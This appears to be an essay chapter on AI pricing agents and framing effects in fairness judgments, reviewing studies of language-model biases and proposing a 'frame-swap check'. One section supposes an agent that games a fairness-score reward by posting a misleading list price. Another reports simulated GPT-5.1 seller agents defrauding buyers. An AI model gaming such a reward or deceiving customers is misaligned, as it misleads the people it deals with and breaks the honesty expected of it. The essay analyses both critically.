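Language models also learn from human writing, so they may reproduce people's fairness judgments before any rater sees their answers. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, put the 1986 snow-shovel question to GPT-4, which is now an old model. Each time, they gave it one of six political identities, from socialist to libertarian, and had the store raise the price from $15 to $16, $20, $40 or $100. They collected 100 answers for each combination, or 2,400 in all.

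GPT-4 rated larger increases as more unfair, and it gave harsher ratings when playing someone on the left. In those roles, it always rated the original increase to $20 as unfair or very unfair. Its answers also varied much less than people's, and in about half of the combinations it gave the same answer all 100 times.

GPT-4's training data probably included discussion of the original study, so Horton and colleagues also tried ten translations, ten stories about other goods and ten stories designed to produce different answers. The political pattern mostly held, though in translation the "liberal" roles accepted price increases slightly more readily than the "moderate" ones. The model had evidently learned more than one famous example. But it may still have learned stereotypes about how socialists and libertarians talk, and an agent can't learn from the study which of the six roles represents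 the public.

In another experiment, which is closer to framing, they asked five models to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, and varied which division the question presented as the current one. All five favored whichever option was the status quo. Presenting an option as the status quo multiplied the odds of choosing it by between about 1.4 for GPT-4o (a log-odds effect of 0.32) and 2.5 for GPT-4 (0.93). The reference point therefore influenced these models, as it does people, although the question was about budgets and not about fairness.

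### Preferring to do nothing

The psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. One of these was omission bias, a tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study used 13 pairs of short stories and that the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did.

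Lee, Song and colleagues built a larger test with 218 pairs. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the model has to say whether the driver should tell the friend to proceed. In the second, the friend is about to go ahead unless the driver objects, and the model has to say whether the driver should stop the friend. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second. The researchers counted this combination as omission bias.

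Omission bias rates among the eight models in the main test ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models showed less bias than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49% for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 11% for the larger one. Five other models ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 25% for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%. These figures overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers selected stories on which different moral theories disagree. The eight models averaged 30% on the selected stories but about 17% on a random sample of all stories.

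A low rate didn't always mean that a model was consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate in the main test, but it recommended acting in both versions of 23% of the pairs, which also reverses the outcome. The researchers then tried four kinds of instruction, with these average results for the eight models:

| Instruction | "No" to both versions | "Yes" to both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
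|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle first | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Give an answer, then argue the opposite | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Give an answer, then imagine the reverse situation | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Imagining the reverse situation, which resembles asking a model to consider the shop's other sign, made the models less consistent. Lee, Song and colleagues suggest that a model that has to answer before reasoning tends to choose inaction and then rationalize it. Reasoning before answering helped, but part of the improvement came with more "yes" answers to both versions.

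Calling two "no" answers a bias assumes that a consistent person must prefer the same outcome in both versions. A person might believe that the driver shouldn't order the deer's death and also has no duty to stop a friend from ending its suffering. Someone who thinks, as Kamm does, that doing and allowing differ morally could give both answers without contradiction. Lee, Song and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that acting or not acting is morally better.

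### Biases with a correct answer

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by defining a bias as a systematic departure from an answer that researchers can compute. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on four families of bias, asking each question with and without a possible trigger for the bias.

The strongest effects came from how the questions presented the options. When the models compared two items, the order determined the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen. On multiple-choice opinion questions, all three picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, when chance would give about 37%. The effects were smaller for errors of judgment such as clinging to a sunk cost, where the trigger moved the models' answers by about 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale.

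Warning the models about a bias greatly reduced their preference for the first option and slightly improved their answers to questions about social stereotypes, but it made their judgment errors about four percentage points more common. Huang and colleagues then identified patterns in Llama's and Qwen's internal activity that accompanied biased answers, and adjusted that activity directly. This reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama's scores on other tests hardly fell, but Qwen's fell by up to 19 points when the researchers targeted judgment errors.

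A developer can safely remove a model's preference for the first option listed, since nobody thinks an option is better because it comes first. The same techniques would work equally well on a tendency to condemn surcharges, but no calculation could show that removing it was an improvement.

The order of the answer options could also bias a fairness test. If a question lists "unfair" before "acceptable", a model that tends to pick the first option will seem stricter than it is.

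### Dividing the treasure

Two recent studies compared models with people on questions about fairness. In *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), each participant played one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. The researchers had answers from 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, and gave each model the same questions in the same order, which produced about 1,500 answers per model.

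Some participants said whether their share was acceptable. Others chose whether to keep it or swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping it as judging it fair.

| Who answered | Judged fair when asked if the share was acceptable | Judged fair when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 14B | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
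| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% |

People's answers depended heavily on whether they were asked if their share was acceptable or if they preferred another. Someone can accept her share and still prefer another, so this isn't necessarily a framing effect. Han and colleagues also say that the two questions pose different decisions. Replacing "acceptable" with "fair" was closer to a change in wording alone. It led the models to approve of fewer shares, although the advanced reasoning models changed less. The 1986 surveys counted "acceptable" as a favorable answer, so a model asked only whether a price is "fair" might look harsher than the public for that reason alone.

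GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the study, gave nearly the same verdict under both questions, mainly because it rejected most shares, including many that people accepted. It matched individual people's answers 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4. An agent's answers can therefore depend less on the question than people's do and still represent people poorly.

The models' written reasoning also changed with the question. When offered a swap, the three models that produced it usually considered only their own gain, except when nobody had a better share. When asked whether a share was acceptable, they more often checked whether it was at least a quarter of the total value or whether another pirate had done better. Developers may therefore set the standard of fairness unintentionally when they decide which question to ask.

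Training on the human answers did not solve the problem. Phi-4 improved on some questions, but mainly by always giving the most common human answer, and Gemma 3 27B lost over 40% of its accuracy on the swap questions. Han and colleagues blame the small amount of data. On a larger scale, an agent that learned to give the most common answer would treat surcharges as unfair and lost discounts as acceptable, and would ignore the large minorities who disagree.

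*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found similar strictness in four older models. An observer saw one player divide 30 points with another and could pay to punish an unfair division. People punished more when the division was more unequal and less when punishment cost more. The models switched abruptly from accepting a 15–15 split to punishing a 16–14 split, and the cost affected most of them less than it affected people. Both people and models punished more when they were first asked to report their emotions, so even an earlier question can change a judgment.

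### Shopping, and the missing test

Newer models remain sensitive to context when they choose products. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the description suggested buying for pleasure rather than for practical reasons. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised premium choices by 36%, although the buyer kept any unspent money either way. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced these effects.

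The models made humanlike choices, but perhaps not for human reasons. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, people care less about price and more about quality when they buy for pleasure. The researchers could measure this in ten models, and only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. A model that condemns surcharges as often as people do might likewise do so for a different reason, such as the words that tend to appear near "surcharge" in news articles.

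None of these experiments tested whether a model judges the shop with the surcharge sign and the shop with the discount sign to be treating their customers fairly. The test would be easier to run on models than on people. A model that sees each sign in a separate conversation has no memory of the other, as Horton and colleagues note of their own experiments, so researchers could compare its two answers without the first affecting the second. They would need to vary the goods, the amounts and the order of the answer options, because the model's training data probably includes discussion of the original surveys. If the model judged only the surcharge unfair, they would still have to find out whether it had inferred a hidden fee, copied a common opinion or reacted to the word "surcharge".

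## Ways an AI agent could treat these judgments in practice

An agent may have to set prices before researchers find out why people dislike surcharges, so its developers have to decide how it should treat people's current judgments. They can choose among four policies.

- Obey: the agent treats the judgment as a constraint. It drops any option that most people call unfair and picks the best remaining one for whomever it works for.
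- Weigh: the agent treats the judgment as evidence about what is fair. It combines this with other reasons and discounts it where wording could have produced it.
- Predict: the agent treats the judgment as a fact about how customers will react. It settles the prices first, then chooses the wording that the fewest people will object to.
- Question: the agent shows people both descriptions, asks whether they should be treated alike, and acts on what people say after comparing them.

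Suppose an agent weighing these judgments starts with even odds that the shop's $3 difference between cash and card is unfair, then learns that most people object to the surcharge sign. If most people would object to 90% of unfair surcharges and 60% of fair ones, their objection multiplies the odds of unfairness by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. The agent also learns that most people accept the discount sign. If they would accept 40% of unfair discounts and 80% of fair ones, their acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The odds of unfairness are now 0.75 to 1, a probability of about 43%. Both findings concern the same prices, so the estimate applies whichever sign the shop uses.

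The calculation assumes that the two reactions are linked only through what is really fair. It also requires those four percentages, which developers can estimate only if they already know which surcharges and discounts are fair. An agent that weighs judgments therefore relies on its developers' moral views, though less openly than one that overrules the public.

### The card fee and a shortage

Suppose a shop sells umbrellas for $20, and during a downpour it has ten left and forty people who want one. The owner could charge $30. Say 70% of customers object to a surcharge sign and 40% to a discount sign.

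Most people would probably object to an AI agent charging more for umbrellas in the rain. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *Does everyone have a price?*, asked 1,202 Dutch adults to rate 15 pricing practices on a seven-point scale. Each practice's score was the percentage who found it acceptable or very acceptable minus the percentage who found it unacceptable or very unacceptable. Charging more for umbrellas in the rain scored −44 when the seller had almost run out and −47 when it had plenty. Economists defend higher prices mainly as a way to allocate scarce goods, but scarcity made almost no difference to these ratings.

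| Policy | Card fee | Umbrella shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Posts $103 with $3 off for cash | Keeps the price at $20 and sells one per customer |
| Weigh | Charges card customers what cards cost the shop, under either sign | Keeps the price at $20 unless a higher price would bring in more umbrellas |
| Predict | Posts $103 with $3 off for cash | Lists umbrellas at $30 all year, with $10 off on dry days |
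| Question | Asks customers about both signs, then follows their considered answer | Asks customers in advance about "$10 more in the rain" and "$10 off when it's dry" |

An agent that obeys people's fairness judgments and one that uses them only to predict reactions would post the same sign for the card fee. But if the owner wanted a $10 fee that most people rejected under both labels, the first agent would give up the fee and the second would look for a third label.

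An agent that obeys these judgments could still charge $30 in the rain, however, if it counts the dry-day discount as a separate option and most people accept it. Its developers could close this loophole by requiring a price to be acceptable under every accurate description, but that would rule out any price that people reject under even one description. The shop could not charge card customers $3 more under either sign, because 70% object to one of them.

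Each policy also has drawbacks. Keeping the price at $20 gives the umbrellas to whoever is first in line, and weighing requires guessing whether more umbrellas could arrive before the rain stops. Questioning takes time, and people standing in the rain may find it hard to think about pricing in general.

### How the agent's role changes the answer

The right policy depends partly on whom the agent works for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behavior it wants its Claude models to have, distinguishes the people Claude acts for, called its principals, from others whose interests it should still consider. According to the document, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation but not represent that side's interests. So an agent should not deceive anyone, but it owes advice and useful information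 mainly to its principals.

A seller's agent should tell the shop's owner frankly that the discount sign will draw fewer complaints only because of its wording, and that a surcharge may reduce sales. In a J.D. Power survey reported in PYMNTS's *Card Surcharges Turn Checkout Into a Loyalty Test as Shoppers Push Back*, 35% of small businesses said they added a surcharge to credit card payments. Of those, 32% said customers canceled purchases because of the fee at least some of the time. The agent should also tell customers both prices before they decide. If it does, it can reasonably predict their reactions and choose the more popular of two accurate signs.

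A buyer's agent should tell her that under either sign she will pay $103 by card. If it followed the public's judgment, it might steer her away from the shop with the surcharge to one where she would pay $104. She is free to choose that, but she should know that she is paying a dollar more.

But seeing through labels isn't enough to protect a buyer. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents buy and sell a service such as a repair. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the seller could tell which. A big repair cost the seller 6 and fixed either problem, while a small repair cost 2 and fixed only a small problem. A working repair was worth 10 to the buyer.

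Suppose buyers can see which repair they received, and two sellers post these prices:

| Seller | Small repair | Big repair | Profit on small | Profit on big | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Seller A looks cheaper but earns more from small repairs, so a selfish seller A will do a small repair even when the buyer needs a big one. Seller B has no reason to cheat. In Erlei and Meub's simulations, the AI buyers focused on low prices and ignored the incentives the markups gave sellers. The AI sellers tried to defraud buyers when they could, but instructing them to care about equality or everyone's total gain almost ended the dishonesty. So developers can't assume that a seller's agent will treat buyers honestly without being told to.

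A neutral adviser should give every shopper the same honest assessment. Giving each shopper the answer it predicts they would like would be flattery. When a shopper complains about either sign, the adviser should explain how the other one would read. Questioning suits this role best, because the adviser doesn't have to set a price and can leave the verdict to the shopper.

An AI agent that designs a tax or benefit has the widest duty. Even if it works for a ministry, it owes honesty to the whole public, including the people who will pay more, because none of them can opt out. For Schelling's tax exercise, it could publish the same table twice, once with the childless family as the baseline and once with the family with children.

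An agent in this role can lose customers by obeying the public. *Consumer Behavior under Benevolent Price Discrimination* (Erlei, Brenig and Engelbrecht, 2024) reports six studies with 3,951 participants. High-income consumers had 100 coins to buy a good priced at 100, while low-income consumers had only 50. One of two stores cut the price to 50 for low-income consumers only. In the first three studies, 30% to 40% of consumers consistently avoided that store, even though in some versions they had to pay 10 coins to switch. It made no difference whether incomes were assigned by luck or earned through work.

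An agent that obeyed these objectors would end a discount that cost them nothing and that let poorer people buy something they otherwise couldn't. But many objectors said the store had unfairly passed them over, so their complaint isn't just a reaction to wording. A designer that weighs judgments could acknowledge this and still decide that helping people who can't afford the product matters more.

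A designer could also win support for an income-based benefit by disguising it under a name that suggests something else. In the Dutch survey, student discounts scored +27, while a market vendor who charged people less if they looked poor scored −22. A defender might say that poor families need the money more than voters need an exact label, but voters who don't know what they are supporting can't hold the government to it, and their support may disappear when they find out.

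### Manipulation through list prices and discounts

Predicting becomes dangerous when developers reward an agent for how fair its prices seem. Suppose an agent earns one point for every customer who finds the price acceptable. A shop sells an item for $100 most of the year, and its owner wants to charge $120 in the ten busiest weeks. The agent can do this in two ways:

- Raise the price from $100 to $120 when demand rises.
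- Post a list price of $120 all year, take off a standing $20 discount, and withdraw the discount when demand rises.

Customers pay $100 for 42 weeks and $120 for ten weeks with either method. If they react as the 1986 respondents did to the two car dealers, 71% will object to the increase and 42% to the withdrawn discount. In a busy week, the agent therefore earns 29 points per hundred customers by raising the price and 58 by withdrawing a discount. It can double its fairness score without changing what anyone pays. Training that rewards the score will favor the discount method, even if nobody programs the agent to mislead people.

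The second method works by misleading customers. A list price suggests what the shop normally charges, but this shop charges it for only ten weeks of the year. A hotel that charges its full rate all summer and offers a discount in winter gives a more accurate impression. An agent can tell these cases apart by stating plainly, "We charge $120 in our ten busiest weeks and $100 the rest of the year." If customers still accept the price after reading this, the discount has not tricked them, but if they change their minds, the agent had profited from a misunderstanding.

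Some companies have learned that people react strongly to prices that rise with demand. In 1999, Coca-Cola's chief executive, Douglas Ivester, told a Brazilian magazine about technology that would let vending machines charge more in hot weather, and argued that this would be fair because people want a cold drink more then. After widespread criticism, the company said it had no plans to introduce such machines. It could have charged the same prices by making the higher price standard and offering a discount in cold weather.

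Wendy's chief executive, Kirk Tanner, told investors in February 2024 that the chain would test "dynamic pricing" as early as 2025. Many people took this to mean higher prices at busy times. Wendy's then said it had no such plans and that its new digital menu boards could help it offer discounts at slower times of day.

Wendy's statement could have described a real difference. If a burger costs $6 and the chain starts charging $5 in mid-afternoon, nobody pays more than before. But if the chain raises the price to $7 and then takes off $1 outside the lunch rush, customers pay the same as if it had added $1 at lunch. The word "discount" is accurate in both cases, so only the earlier price shows whether customers are worse off. To describe a discount honestly, an agent should therefore keep a record of past prices and show it to anyone who asks.

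Calling a price difference a discount doesn't always satisfy people. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount that in 2000, Amazon reportedly charged existing customers more than new customers for DVDs. The company said it had only been testing random discounts, but it refunded customers who had paid more than the average price. In the first of the two Dutch surveys, more than 80% of 1,233 people found it unacceptable for an online store to charge people different prices for the same product. When the question described a discount based on online behavior, about 65% still found it unacceptable.

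The gap was larger among the 15 practices in the second Dutch survey. The five described only as lower prices or discounts scored +10 on average, and the eight described only as higher prices scored −33. But the practices also differed, with student discounts in the first group and expensive food at airports in the second, so these averages can't show how much of the gap came from the wording.

Developers can remove much of the incentive to manipulate by showing raters a table of a full year's prices, without any labels. The agent would earn the same score for both methods. But few customers ever see such a table, so developers would still need to check separately whether the signs in the shop mislead anyone.

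### The frame-swap check

An agent can put the policy of questioning into practice with a procedure that might be called a frame-swap check. For the card fee, it would work like this:

1. Write equivalent versions. The agent writes the surcharge sign, the discount sign and a plain sign that lists the cash and card prices. It applies the equivalence test to make sure that all three give the same facts at the same time.
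2. Judge each version alone. Separate groups of customers rate one sign each. The agent also rates each sign in a separate conversation, which shows whether its own judgment depends on the wording.
3. Show both labels to the people affected. A new group sees the surcharge and discount signs together, in random order. It should include people who usually pay by card and people who usually pay cash.
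4. Ask whether the signs should be treated alike, and why. Those who say yes then say whether the price difference is fair. Those who say no explain what makes the difference.
5. Act on the considered answer. If most people accept the difference under both signs, the shop can use whichever sign is clearer. If most reject it under both, the shop should change the prices. If many people treat the signs differently for a reason that holds up, the agent should respect that reason. It can correct a factual mistake and ask again.

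Suppose 200 customers see both signs, and 110 say the signs are equally fair, 60 say they are equally unfair, and 30 say only the surcharge is unfair. The agent can keep the $3 difference, but not with much confidence. The 55% who call the signs equally fair is an estimate with a margin of error of about seven points, so the true figure could be below half. The agent would need to ask almost 400 people to reduce the margin to five points.

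Running this check on every price would be too much work for an agent that changes thousands of prices an hour. The agent could instead check general practices, such as passing on card costs or charging more in a storm, and apply the results to individual products. It would have to repeat the checks from time to time, since opinions about a practice can change as it becomes common.

The check can also fail for reasons that a larger sample won't fix. An agent working toward a particular result can make one version sound more attractive than the other, so someone with no stake in the price should review the wording. People who see the two versions together may also try to look consistent or focus on whatever is easiest to compare. In the Dutch survey, the only two practices described in terms of both higher and lower prices scored −75 and −48, among the worst results. Two examples prove little,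 especially since one was a hotel website that charged Apple users more, but they suggest that people who see both sides of a price difference may condemn it rather than accept it.

The people who answer may also have a stake in the result, as current tenants would if a landlord's AI agent asked them about rents for newcomers. A majority can also be wrong about the price, even after thinking carefully.

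### What the law requires

Laws and card network rules already settle some of these choices. Many US states treat a surcharge differently from a cash discount, according to PYMNTS. Connecticut bans credit card surcharges but generally not cash discounts. Oklahoma allows surcharges of up to 2%. Visa limits a US merchant's surcharge to what cards cost the merchant or 3%, whichever is lower. Mastercard has a similar rule with a 4% limit.

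The shop's $3 surcharge on a $100 item is therefore illegal in Connecticut and too high in Oklahoma. Under Visa's rule, it is allowed elsewhere only if card payments cost the shop at least 3%. The card networks' limits resemble dual entitlement because they let a merchant recover a cost but not profit from the fee. Connecticut's distinction is harder to defend that way because it depends on the label. An agent still has to follow Connecticut's law, and should tell the owner that the law is the reason for the sign.

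Rules on reference prices address the false list price more directly. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's guides on deceptive pricing, a former price is a genuine basis for comparison only if the seller offered the product at that price openly, regularly and for a reasonably long time. In the European Union, a shop that announces a price reduction generally has to state the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days. Under this rule, a shop that has sold an item for $100 for months couldn't advertise it as $20 off $120, because $100 is the lowest recent price. The rule applies only to announced reductions, so it doesn't stop the shop from charging $120 when demand rises.

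New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, generally requires businesses that set individual prices with an algorithm and a customer's personal data to disclose this next to the price. In the Dutch survey, almost 80% of people wanted online stores to disclose such price differences. But the New York notice doesn't show whether a customer is paying more or less than others, and it isn't required for an umbrella price that rises for everyone when it rains, so complying with the law is only part of being honest about a price.

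### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published principles cover some of what the law leaves open. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should avoid creating false impressions, including through technically true statements and selective framing. That would rule out posting a $120 list price only to make $100 look cheap. Some cash discounts would still be acceptable, since Claude should also respect a business's right to make reasonable decisions about its products without justifying them.

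The constitution's approach to moral questions is close to weighing. Claude is meant to remain uncertain where thoughtful people disagree, and to revise principles and intuitions in light of each other. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this may give intuitions too much credit, because both ethicists and ordinary people often get things badly wrong where economics or large numbers are involved. He considers a blend of everyone's intuitions better than most alternatives, but not good enough. His objection is strongest for shortages, where people may overlook how prices affect supply, and weaker for a card fee, which involves little economics.

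OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version says models should follow relevant social norms and strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. These aims can conflict over surcharges, because following the norm means avoiding the unpopular sign, while helping people understand means telling them that both signs describe the same prices. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) also prohibited using its models for large-scale manipulation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the strictest limits, including this one, haven't changed. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

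A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the revised Model Spec applies directly to the frame-swap check. OpenAI wants a model to consider how someone might respond to overlooked facts or a chance to think again, but not to treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. An agent could easily simulate a thousand customers comparing the two signs, much more cheaply than asking 400 real ones. By OpenAI's standard, the agent could use the simulation to write better questions, but it would still have to ask people.
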